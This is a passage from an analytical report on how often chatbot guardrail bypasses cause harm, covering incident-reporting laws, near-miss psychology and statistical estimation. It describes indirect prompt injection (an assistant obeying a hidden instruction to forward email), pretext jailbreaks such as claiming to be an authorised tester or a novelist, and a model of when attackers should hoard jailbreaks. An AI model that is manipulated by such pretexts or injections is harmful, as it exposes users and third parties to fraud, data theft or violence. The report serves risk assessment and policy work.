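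Hoffmann classifies jailbreaking as an attack on an AI system that can then enable misuse. She found that most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm, which fits the ten entries above. Her study came out in October 2025, before the Mexican intrusion and the rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026, so the proportion of attacks that cause harm may have changed since. She also notes that journalists favour dramatic stories, which probably makes deliberate misuse look more common than it is.

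Her study did not measure how much technical skill the misuse required, but an earlier review by researchers at Google DeepMind looked at this. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) covers about 200 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited what the tools could already do, usually with little technical expertise, instead of attacking the tools themselves. Impersonating real people was among the most common tactics.

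That review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI agents that can carry out a hack. Its sample also overrepresents unskilled misuse, because fake videos of politicians, which are made to be seen, are easier to find than hacks by competent intruders, who try to avoid detection. However, the attackers' logs from 2026 suggest that getting past a guardrail often still takes little skill.

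Reviews by specialists can also mix tests with real events. The Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collects mental health harms found by searching academic databases and news media between November 2024 and July 2025. Its section on suicide includes both a test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old and a lawsuit over the death of a real teenager. The report acknowledges that it combines the two, and it describes its evidence as anecdotal because nobody was monitoring such harms systematically.

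It also makes the opposite error from the Grok-4 entry by presenting a real case as a test. It describes someone who "stress tested" the companion app Replika by expressing an intention to kill the Queen, but the BBC article it cites is about Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021. Such errors would make a count of harm too low.

### The duty to report

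Reporting laws could produce better records than news coverage, because companies hold the chat logs and governments can require them to disclose what they find. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets a general reporting duty for the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice adds detailed deadlines.

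| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases |
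| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

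The American reporting threshold is very high. California's law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law also covers death or injury after someone steals a model's files or a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law, as amended, largely follows these definitions.

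The Tumbler Ridge shooting, the worst in the police and court files, killed eight people and falls outside this definition. A similar attack with 60 deaths would also fall outside it if the killer used ordinary guns and the chatbot only gave advice. The 24-hour rule would not have applied to OpenAI's debate over the shooter's account in June 2025, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

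Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Auditors may find events that fall below a reporting threshold, depending on what the developers let them examine.

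Europe's threshold is much lower. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code allows two days to report disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

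The code also comes closest to recording bypasses, because companies that sign it agree to explain which outputs contributed to an incident, what inputs produced them and whether anyone circumvented the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta declined and is bound only by the Act's more general duty. A separate part of the Act requires reports on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but an ordinary chatbot is not usually one of them.

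Outsiders will see little of this. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027. The AI Office must also protect confidential information. A researcher might learn that companies reported three incidents in a year, but not whether any involved a jailbreak.

A high threshold spares officials from sorting through thousands of minor complaints, and other industries have faced the same choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and reports of near misses can work together. California lets the public submit reports, but only about the critical safety incidents that companies must report.

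### One suicide and one data theft

Suppose someone persuades a chatbot to discuss suicide by claiming to be writing a novel, and later dies. The company would not have to report the death under the California or New York law, even though the user bypassed a guardrail. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that answers its user's question has not escaped anyone's control.

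If the person lived in France and the chatbot ran on one of the most powerful models, the company would probably have to report the death to the AI Office, within ten days if it had signed the code. But the deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. Adam Raine's parents sued about four months after he died, and a family that never read the chats would not know to alert the company.

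The company would also have to accept that its model may have contributed to the death. Under the code, a reasonable suspicion is enough. But a company that denies in court that its chatbot caused a death has an obvious reason to interpret "led to" narrowly in a report about the same event.

Suppose a hacker tells a coding assistant that he is an authorised tester and uses it to steal customer records from one firm. In almost any realistic version of this case, California and New York would not require the AI company to report it. They would require a report only if the loss exceeded $1 billion and the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Even a theft that large might not qualify if the hacker chose the target and directed the work.

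It is less certain whether European rules would require a report. The code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and the theft of personal data may also breach laws that protect fundamental rights. A company would find it hard to justify not reporting a large theft of medical records, but it could reasonably argue that the theft of a short list of business email addresses was not serious enough to report.

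Under European data protection law, the firm that lost the data must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours if the theft puts people at risk. Its notice must describe the data, the number of people affected and the likely consequences, but need not mention the software the hacker used. The firm may not know that a chatbot was involved, and the AI company may not know whose records the hacker took. The theft could therefore appear in official breach statistics even though no regulator had asked for the chat log containing the false claim that made it possible.

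## Whether the absence of a disaster is luck

No public record describes an attack that killed hundreds of people and depended on getting past a chatbot's guardrails. Gaps in reporting can hide a suicide or a data theft, but they could hardly hide an attack of that size. Several security researchers think guardrails explain little of this absence, and at least one senator expects it to end.

### Who makes the argument

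In December 2025, the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky interviewed Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to trick AI systems. Lenny's Podcast's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* introduces the episode by claiming that "we've been lucky" to see so little harm, and the only reason it gives is the weakness of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can act, for example by sending email, as well as answer questions. In the transcript, Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, Rachitsky reads a statement from Alex Komoroske, formerly of Google and Stripe, that there hasn't been a massive attack because of "how early the adoption is, not because it's secured". Schulhoff says he completely agrees.

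Schulhoff makes the same case in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He says nobody had yet seen a really damaging jailbreak or prompt injection (a related attack), partly because companies had deployed few agents and partly because the agents weren't very good. He expects people to get hurt, or to lose money or data, as better agents come into use.

In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger compares AI companies to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when earlier successful flights had persuaded people to tolerate a known fault. He argues that companies that let unreliable models take important actions mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, shared the essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before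 it caused economic harm that made headlines.

Senator Hassan was more confident in her "when—not if" warning about a major attack, which accompanied GAO's covert test in November 2026. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she plans at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027. "When—not if" is true of almost any risk over a long enough period, so the phrase means little without a yearly probability. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 10% over ten years, and a 20% chance to nearly 90%.

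### Agents and chatbots

Schulhoff, Komoroske and Rehberger were talking largely about indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document, web page or email that an agent will read. Schulhoff gives the example of an assistant that reads its owner's email, finds a hidden instruction to forward messages to a stranger, and follows it. The victim is the owner, who did nothing wrong. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user wants the forbidden help and usually has to carry out the harm himself.

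Low adoption is a good explanation for the lack of a massive attack through AI agents, because an attacker can't steal mail from many people through an assistant that few have installed. It doesn't explain the lack of a disaster involving chatbots, since OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users.

Schulhoff told Rachitsky that chatbots could do only "very limited" damage, assuming they didn't invent a new bioweapon. In his essay, he advises companies that run a simple customer-service bot not to bother with filters, because a user could get the same forbidden text from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His view of ordinary chatbots is therefore close to the sceptics', but many people worry most about the exception he makes, a new bioweapon.

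The two subjects overlap when a malicious user directs a capable agent, as the hackers who jailbroke coding assistants did. Schulhoff's point that agents were too weak to do much damage applied to those users too, but it was already becoming outdated. In the same interview, he described the suspected Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The weakness of agents also doesn't explain why nobody has yet succeeded in using a chatbot's advice to carry out a physical attack.

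### What has not happened yet

Schulhoff said in December 2025 that there had not been a very damaging event. A year later, that is no longer true of hacking, because of the Mexican government intrusion and others like it.

Someone who had bypassed a chatbot's guardrails has also committed a mass killing. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people after returning to ChatGPT on a second account. According to AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), she told the chatbot that OpenAI had deactivated her earlier account over violent content.

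There has still been no mass-casualty attack that *depended* on a bypass, meaning one that probably would have failed or never happened if the guardrail had held. On the four-grade scale, such an attack would be a grade 4 case with many victims.

Whether Tumbler Ridge is such a case is a matter of judgement. Nothing published shows that the shooter needed ChatGPT to carry out the attack. But according to CBS News, the part that ChatGPT allegedly helped her 3D-print was a high-capacity magazine, which would matter a great deal if she used one in the attack. The attack might also have depended on the bypass if the replies on her second account led her to turn a fantasy into a plan. Some of the relevant chats are still secret, so the evidence could change.

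Lee Pike instead defines a disaster by how people react to it. In November 2025 he wrote that AI had not yet had its "Challenger-scale disaster", meaning an event so catastrophic and public that it forces a complete rethink of safety standards. By this definition, several AI-assisted killings might not count as a disaster in a society that had become used to them.

The narrower definition has a similar weakness. It is the right one for judging whether guardrails prevent the worst outcomes, but people can keep narrowing it after each new harm until no harm qualifies as a disaster. Anyone who cites the lack of a disaster should therefore say in advance what would count as one.

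### The premises

Applied to chatbots, the argument has five steps and a conclusion:

1. A determined person can get past the guardrails of any major chatbot in hours or days.
2. The resulting help could make the difference between a failed mass-casualty attack and a successful one.
3. No such attack has happened.
4. Something other than the guardrails must therefore be preventing it.
5. Nobody controls that something, and it may not last.

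The conclusion is that the quiet so far should reassure nobody, and that a disaster will probably come unless guardrails improve.

The first step has the most support. Schulhoff told Rachitsky about a study he worked on with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in which human attackers beat every defence in perhaps 10 to 30 attempts. Automated attackers needed far more attempts and still succeeded only about 90% of the time. Schulhoff sells courses on testing AI systems, so he benefits if the subject seems urgent, but his results are consistent with tests by GAO and the British government's AI Security Institute. Lichtenberg notes that GAO's report cites a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic acknowledges that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

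In online discussions, some AI safety researchers have guessed that jailbreaking almost any model takes about ten hours of work. A method that works on a wide range of biology questions may take several times as long to find. But even 40 hours would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a biological weapon.

The first step may not stay true. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one AI model tried to jailbreak another. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker, and the paper forecasts that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. But it represents a human by a score on a test of academic knowledge, which is a poor measure of skill at lying. An attacker can also get help from a strong open-weight model, and the study found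 that stronger models are better attackers.

The second step is much weaker. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 chatbots, and nobody has published a similar trial of the models available in late 2026. If a bypass adds little to a physical attack, that is enough to explain why no attack has depended on one.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Guardrails that a persistent tester can defeat may still deter impulsive or badly organised people, so they could partly explain the absence of a disaster even though every one of them can fail.

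Without the fourth step, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion that the lack of a disaster is weak evidence of adequate guardrails. This is much easier to defend than Hassan's prediction because it doesn't depend on when an attack will come.

### Challenger and near misses

Rehberger took the phrase "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After several flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of these seals, which the design did not allow for. Each time, NASA decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. The next review compared new damage with what NASA had accepted last time, instead of with the original standard. The limit moved a little with each flight, until all seven people on board died in a cold-weather launch in January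 1986.

People in an organisation can break rules without realising it. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes a definition of the normalization of deviance in which they get so used to a deviant practice that they stop seeing it as deviant, although outsiders still do.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he objected that NASA had treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, when the erosion of O-ring seals on those flights was a warning that something was wrong. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot doesn't make the next one safer.

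Psychologists have studied the same mistake in individuals. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined how this effect depends on people's interpretation of the event. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

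Many near misses can be read in two ways. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Dillon thinks these experiences mainly change how bad people expect a hazard to be, not how likely they think it is. If so, giving people more accurate probabilities won't be enough to correct a mistaken reading.

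Alarming accounts of near misses may remove false reassurance without making people more careful than they were before. According to AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, people who hear about a near miss described in this way, as a "vulnerable" one, are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near miss at all.

This research explains how sensible people could become complacent about chatbots, but it can't show that they have. Dillon counts an event as a near miss only if there was a real prospect of disaster and chance averted it, and most published jailbreaks don't qualify. GAO's investigators, for example, had no intention of bombing anything. A closer parallel is a reviewer at an AI company who reads violent chats all day. Most of the users presumably never hurt anyone, and after several hundred such cases the reviewer may worry less about the next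 one than they should. Nobody has shown that this influenced OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but the company's internal records could reveal whether its standard for calling the police had gradually changed.

The shuttle comparison is also imperfect because every launch risked an O-ring failure regardless of anyone's intentions, whereas a bypass is dangerous only if the user wants to hurt people and is able to. A thousand bypasses by hobbyists therefore do not carry the same risk as a thousand launches.

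### What a clean record can show

Suppose that n people have bypassed a chatbot's guardrails and seriously attempted a mass-casualty attack, each with the same independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible by the usual 95% standard, we ask when n failures in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

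Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

The limit is 6% each if there have been 50 serious attackers and 0.03% each if there have been 10,000, and nobody knows which count is closer to the truth. Using the number of chatbot users as n would be wrong, because nearly all of them have never tried to hurt anyone.

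Even a large n offers limited reassurance, because n attempts without a disaster are consistent with about three disasters in the next n. After 10,000 such attempts, the chance of disaster per attempt could still be as high as 0.03%, and at that rate we would expect three disasters in the next 10,000. After 50, the chance could be as high as 6%, and we would again expect three in the next 50. Three is the upper limit rather than a forecast, but the record doesn't justify a forecast of zero either.

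The space shuttle's short record of 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch was almost no help in deciding between two NASA estimates of the risk. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reports that managers put the chance of a catastrophic rocket failure at one in 100,000, while lower-level engineers put it at about one in 100. After 24 flights, the 3/n limit was about 12%, well above both estimates. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79).

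The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Suppose we start out 50% confident that they are adequate. If they are, the chance of getting through the period without a disaster is 0.95. If they aren't, it is still 0.80, because attackers are rare and often fail. Bayes' rule gives our confidence after a period with no disaster:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

After years without a disaster, our confidence that the guardrails are adequate rises from 50% to only 54%. A single disaster would cut it from 50% to 20%, because a disaster has a probability of 0.05 with adequate guardrails and 0.20 without them.

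The result depends heavily on the invented 0.80 chance of avoiding a disaster with inadequate guardrails. If that chance were only 0.10, a period without a disaster would raise our confidence in the guardrails to about 90%. A chance that low would be right if many capable people were trying to commit mass murder and only guardrails stood in their way. If hardly anyone is trying, the chance of avoiding a disaster is nearly the same with good guardrails as with bad ones, so we learn almost nothing about the guardrails from the absence of one.

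The more that other things protect us from a disaster, the weaker its absence is as evidence about guardrails. Those same protections also make a future disaster less likely. Someone who argues that guardrails are irrelevant because would-be mass murderers are rare and incompetent is also giving a reason not to expect an attack soon.

### Other explanations for the quiet

At least six explanations other than guardrails could account for the absence of a disaster. They could all be true, but they lead to different predictions, and different events could end the protection each one describes.

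| Explanation | What it predicts | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people want mass harm | Few attempts, with or without AI | A small rise in the number of attackers |
| The output adds little | Attackers do about as well without a bypass | More capable models |
| Other tools serve as well | Attackers switch tools after a refusal | Company models moving well ahead of open-weight ones |
| Later barriers stop attackers | Failed attacks, and arrests before an attack | AI help with the practical steps |
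| Monitoring catches attackers | Bans and police referrals, followed by arrests | A move to models that run offline |
| Attackers save their best methods | A quiet period, then a burst of strong attacks | The release of a model worth using them on |

The police and court files fit the idea that few people want mass harm. Most of the people in them wanted to die, to take drugs or to kill a few people, and the hackers wanted money, information or political advantage. But this can't fully explain the absence of a disaster. If one in ten million of OpenAI's weekly users wanted to kill a crowd, that would be 120 people, and the shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge show that some chatbot users attack crowds.

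Researchers who doubt that jailbreaks matter much usually say that the output adds little. Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that harm from jailbroken models was "rather limited", if there was any. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, calls the impact "relatively modest" because people can find most of the information through search engines, textbooks and online communities. He expects the impact to grow as models gain autonomy. Since the intrusions of 2026, neither statement holds for hacking, but both are still reasonable for physical attacks.

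Trials found large benefits from AI in computer-based work and little clear benefit in laboratory work, and serious harm has appeared mainly on computers. That match is some of the best evidence for this explanation, but other things could produce the same pattern. Hacking is profitable and its victims often keep logs, while few people would profit from releasing a virus. The time saving that GAO described might also matter to someone who would otherwise have lost interest.

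There is good evidence that attackers switch tools. One hacker in the Cisco Talos logs moved to an uncensored model after the first one refused, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. But substitution only explains why an attack would not need a bypassed chatbot. If an open-weight model or a textbook worked just as well, we would expect to see mass-casualty attacks that used those instead. Such attacks are rare, which suggests that much of the explanation is lack of intent or later barriers.

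Later barriers to an attack include the difficulty of buying materials, the skill needed to use them, and the police. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege he used AI in the potential planning, but most details remain secret. If the allegation is true, his arrest is what we would expect if later barriers stop attacks. It could still have been luck, depending on whether the police had been watching him for months or happened to get a tip the day before.

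There is much less evidence that monitoring catches attackers. OpenAI has not said how many of its police referrals involved plans for mass violence or led to an arrest. Tumbler Ridge is a clear failure, since McQue reports that the company did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings. Monitoring may work better against people who need help over a long period, especially since their early attempts to find a jailbreak could attract attention. Cases where monitoring caught such a person might never become public, so the lack of known examples doesn't prove that there are none.

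### Whether attackers are saving their jailbreaks

The last explanation is the most worrying, because it would mean that the jailbreaks we see are weaker than those that attackers hold in reserve. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of when an attacker should wait. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for a company to discover and block. If the attacker saves it, it may stop working, but the attacker may also be able to do more with it on a future model.

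Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which it has a 50% chance of ceasing to work. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value for the attacker, so the expected value of waiting Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would then be worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

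Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

If the calculated wait is negative, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak at once. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value, but with a half-life of two months there is no reason to wait.

The model leaves out some reasons to use a jailbreak now rather than save it. A criminal who needs money may not want to wait a year for it, and could be in prison by then. Many attackers can use a jailbreak repeatedly before a company notices, so using it today may not mean losing it. The essay compares jailbreaks to software flaws, which some well-funded groups stockpile. Stockpiling jailbreaks is plausible for a government agency but less so for a lone attacker who intends to act once.

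Most of the hackers in the attackers' logs simply claimed, falsely, to have permission. They might have been saving a better method, or they might not have needed one. The attacks of autumn 2026 do not look like the predicted burst, because many relied on cheap open models and familiar weaknesses. The theory also predicts a quiet period before the burst, so quiet alone can't count against it. A better test would be whether previously unknown jailbreaks appear in real attacks soon after a company releases a much more capable model.

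The best-supported explanations for the absence of a disaster are that few people intend to cause one, that chatbots help little with physical attacks, and that attackers face further barriers later on. The evidence is weakest for the explanations that monitoring stops attacks and that people are saving jailbreaks for later. The first three protections are already much weaker against hackers.

### Whether "luck" is the right word

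"Luck" can mean that the same conditions could easily have produced a different result, as in Russian roulette. It can also mean benefiting from conditions one did nothing to create. People arguing about chatbots often switch between these meanings, although the two call for different responses.

If attackers have repeatedly come close and failed by chance, each new year carries about the same risk as the last, and companies should strengthen guardrails immediately. Evidence for this would include cases where a bypass supplied something essential but the bomb failed to go off or police uncovered the plot by accident. The public record contains very few possible cases and no confirmed ones.

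The absence of a disaster is better described as luck in the sense that it depends on conditions AI companies didn't create. They did not make laboratory work difficult or make people reluctant to commit mass murder, so they can't claim credit for either. But a result that depends on such conditions isn't a fluke, and some of them are quite stable. People's reluctance to kill strangers will probably not change much by next year, but the quality of a chatbot's advice might, and so might the number of practical tasks an AI system can carry out by itself.

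Komoroske's own explanation, low adoption, is of this kind. Low adoption is temporary and has little to do with chance, and companies are working hard to end it. Calling it luck makes the danger sound unpredictable, even though anyone can watch adoption grow.

Calling the absence of a disaster luck is also unfair to people outside the AI companies. Police officers who investigate threats and shopkeepers who report suspicious purchases are deliberate safeguards. Their work becomes harder if chatbots make many more people capable of carrying out attacks. A company that relies on them without paying for their work or telling them what it knows shifts part of its risk to the public.

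### The year since December 2025

Schulhoff's prediction that better agents would cause people to lose money and data has held up well. Hackers stole government records in Mexico with an agent's help, and British and American authorities reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. In most of these cases, people directed the agents themselves, whereas Schulhoff and Rehberger had stressed hidden instructions in emails and web pages. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that weak agents had been limiting the damage than they are for any particular view of prompt injection.

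The evidence on complacency from 2026 is mixed. In June, the discovery of a Fable 5 bypass led to export controls and a stricter filter, even though the bypass had no known victim. The AI Security Institute also found that protection against biological misuse had been improving. NASA did the opposite with its O-rings, loosening its standard after each warning. But attackers were still succeeding with ordinary pretexts years after researchers had first described them, according to logs published in August. GAO also made no recommendations after its test.

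The lack of a mass-casualty attack that depended on a bypass is evidence that guardrails are adequate, because models became much more capable during the year. With the same figures as before, a second quiet period would raise our confidence in guardrails from 54% to just under 59%. If stronger models made attacks easier, and the chance of a quiet period without adequate guardrails fell from 0.80 to 0.60, our confidence would rise to about 65%. But if the new models added little to a physical attack, or too few people tried to use them for one, even the smaller increase would be too large.

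## The data needed to estimate how often bypasses cause harm

Estimating how often bypasses cause harm requires knowing how many bypasses there were, how many led to recorded harm, and how much harm went unrecorded. A useful estimate has to come from the smaller harms that do happen, because another year without a disaster barely changes our confidence in guardrails.

### Four meanings of "how often"

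| Measure | Denominator | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per user | Everyone who uses the chatbot | Companies, which sometimes publish totals |
| Harms per attempt | Every effort to get forbidden help, including those that failed | Companies, from their logs |
| Harms per successful bypass | Every bypass that worked | Companies, but only the bypasses they notice |
| Share of chatbot-related harms that involved a bypass | All harms in which a chatbot played a part | Police, courts, hospitals and companies together |

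These measures can move in different directions. Suppose people make two million attempts in a year, half of them succeed, and 40 lead to harm. The company then adds a filter that stops 500,000 of the successful ones, all by hobbyists. There are still 40 harms, so harms per attempt stay at 20 per million, but harms per bypass double from 40 to 80 per million. Anyone who looked only at harms per bypass would think the product had become more dangerous.

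The share of harms that involved a bypass is the most useful measure for deciding what to fix. If it is 10%, preventing every bypass would still leave 90% of the harms.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that only a handful of AI companies hold data on real-world use. These companies can count rare events. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. That is about five conversations if the percentage applies to the whole sample, and a count of five is consistent with a true average anywhere from two to twelve. The figure also counts requests whether or not Claude complied.

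Financial disclosures don't supply the missing data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US stock market regulator. Those filings leave out privately held companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### Recorded harms and missed harms

Let R be the number of recorded harms that involved a bypass, d the detection probability, and B the number of successful bypasses. Then

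true harms = R / d

harms per successful bypass = (R / d) / B

Suppose there are 20 recorded harms and one million successful bypasses. If d, the share of harms that are recorded, is 50%, the true number of harms is 40, or one for every 25,000 bypasses. If d is 5%, the true number is 400, or one for every 2,500. The same records can therefore correspond to harm rates that differ by a factor of ten.

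Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with a chatbot and record it, so the detection probability, d, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If they are 90%, 20% and 50%, d is only 9%, even though nearly all the harm gets noticed.

Each kind of harm needs its own estimate of d, because a single average can be badly misleading. In the earlier invented example, police found the chats in nine of ten attacks, while families publicised five of 100 private deaths. Dividing each count by its own detection probability gives the correct total of 110 cases. Dividing all 14 cases by the average of the two probabilities, 47.5%, gives only about 29.

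B is uncertain too, and missing some bypasses makes the estimated rate too high, the opposite of missing some harms. If companies notice only a quarter of successful bypasses, the true number is four million instead of one million, and every rate above falls by three-quarters. Together, the two uncertainties give a range of 10 to 400 harms per million bypasses. If R is zero, the formula gives zero whatever d is, so an upper limit, such as one from the 3/n rule, is more informative.

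### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Nobody can look up the detection probability, but comparing two independent lists of cases can provide an estimate. Suppose a hospital network records 40 cases, a company's investigators record 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The hospitals found 12 of the company's 30 cases, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all cases, their 40 cases imply a total of 100:

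40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither. With numbers this small, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Two databases that both collect newspaper stories don't meet this condition, because both will include a famous lawsuit and miss a death that no newspaper covered. If shared sources raised the overlap from 12 cases to 24, the formula would give an estimated total of 50, with only four cases missing from both lists.

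*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC. All three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, so comparing them would mostly show how thoroughly each one covers the same sources.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The lower bound is less reliable for bypasses, because some jailbreak entries in the databases describe researchers' tests that harmed no one.

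Hospital records and company logs would be a better pair, though they are not fully independent either. A hospital may tell a family to report a death to the company, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Matching cases is also difficult once hospitals and companies have removed names. If researchers failed to recognise four of the 12 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

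### What an incident record would need

Eight fields would be enough to calculate these rates and grade the evidence. The table shows their values for the invented fraudster who wanted a fake bank letter.

| Field | The fraudster's record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, used through the company's website | Comparing products and updates |
| Guardrail layers active | Trained refusal and output filter, but no identity check | Finding which layer failed |
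| Refusal | Yes, once | Counting failed attempts |
| Kind of bypass | Pretext: staff training | Separating bypasses from guardrail failures |
| What the output added | A more fluent letter than the old one he could have copied | Judging whether he needed the bypass |
| Act | He sent 3,000 letters | Separating use from possession |
| Harm | One victim lost £4,000 | Separating realised harm from near misses |
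| Strength of evidence | Chat log and bank records; the added value is an estimate | Leaving out weak cases |

The record needs separate fields for the refusal and the bypass, because someone who opens with a pretext may never meet a refusal.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed template that covers part of this. It requires the model's name and version and has an optional field for known safeguards. Reporters also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which is sensible because Paeth and colleagues found that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable in such records. But the template has no field for a refusal or a bypass, so a jailbreak might be recorded under "user behaviour", alongside an honest user's mistake.

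*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said they needed to know the version, the user's location and whether the user had reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

Adding fields can reduce the number of completed reports, because people abandon long forms. The forms in the survey ranged from seven fields to 53. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Similarly, a form could ask about the bypass method only after the reporter says the user got round a safeguard.

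### Near misses in aviation

Aviation began systematically collecting reports of near misses after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. According to NASA (2021), TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in December 1974 after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

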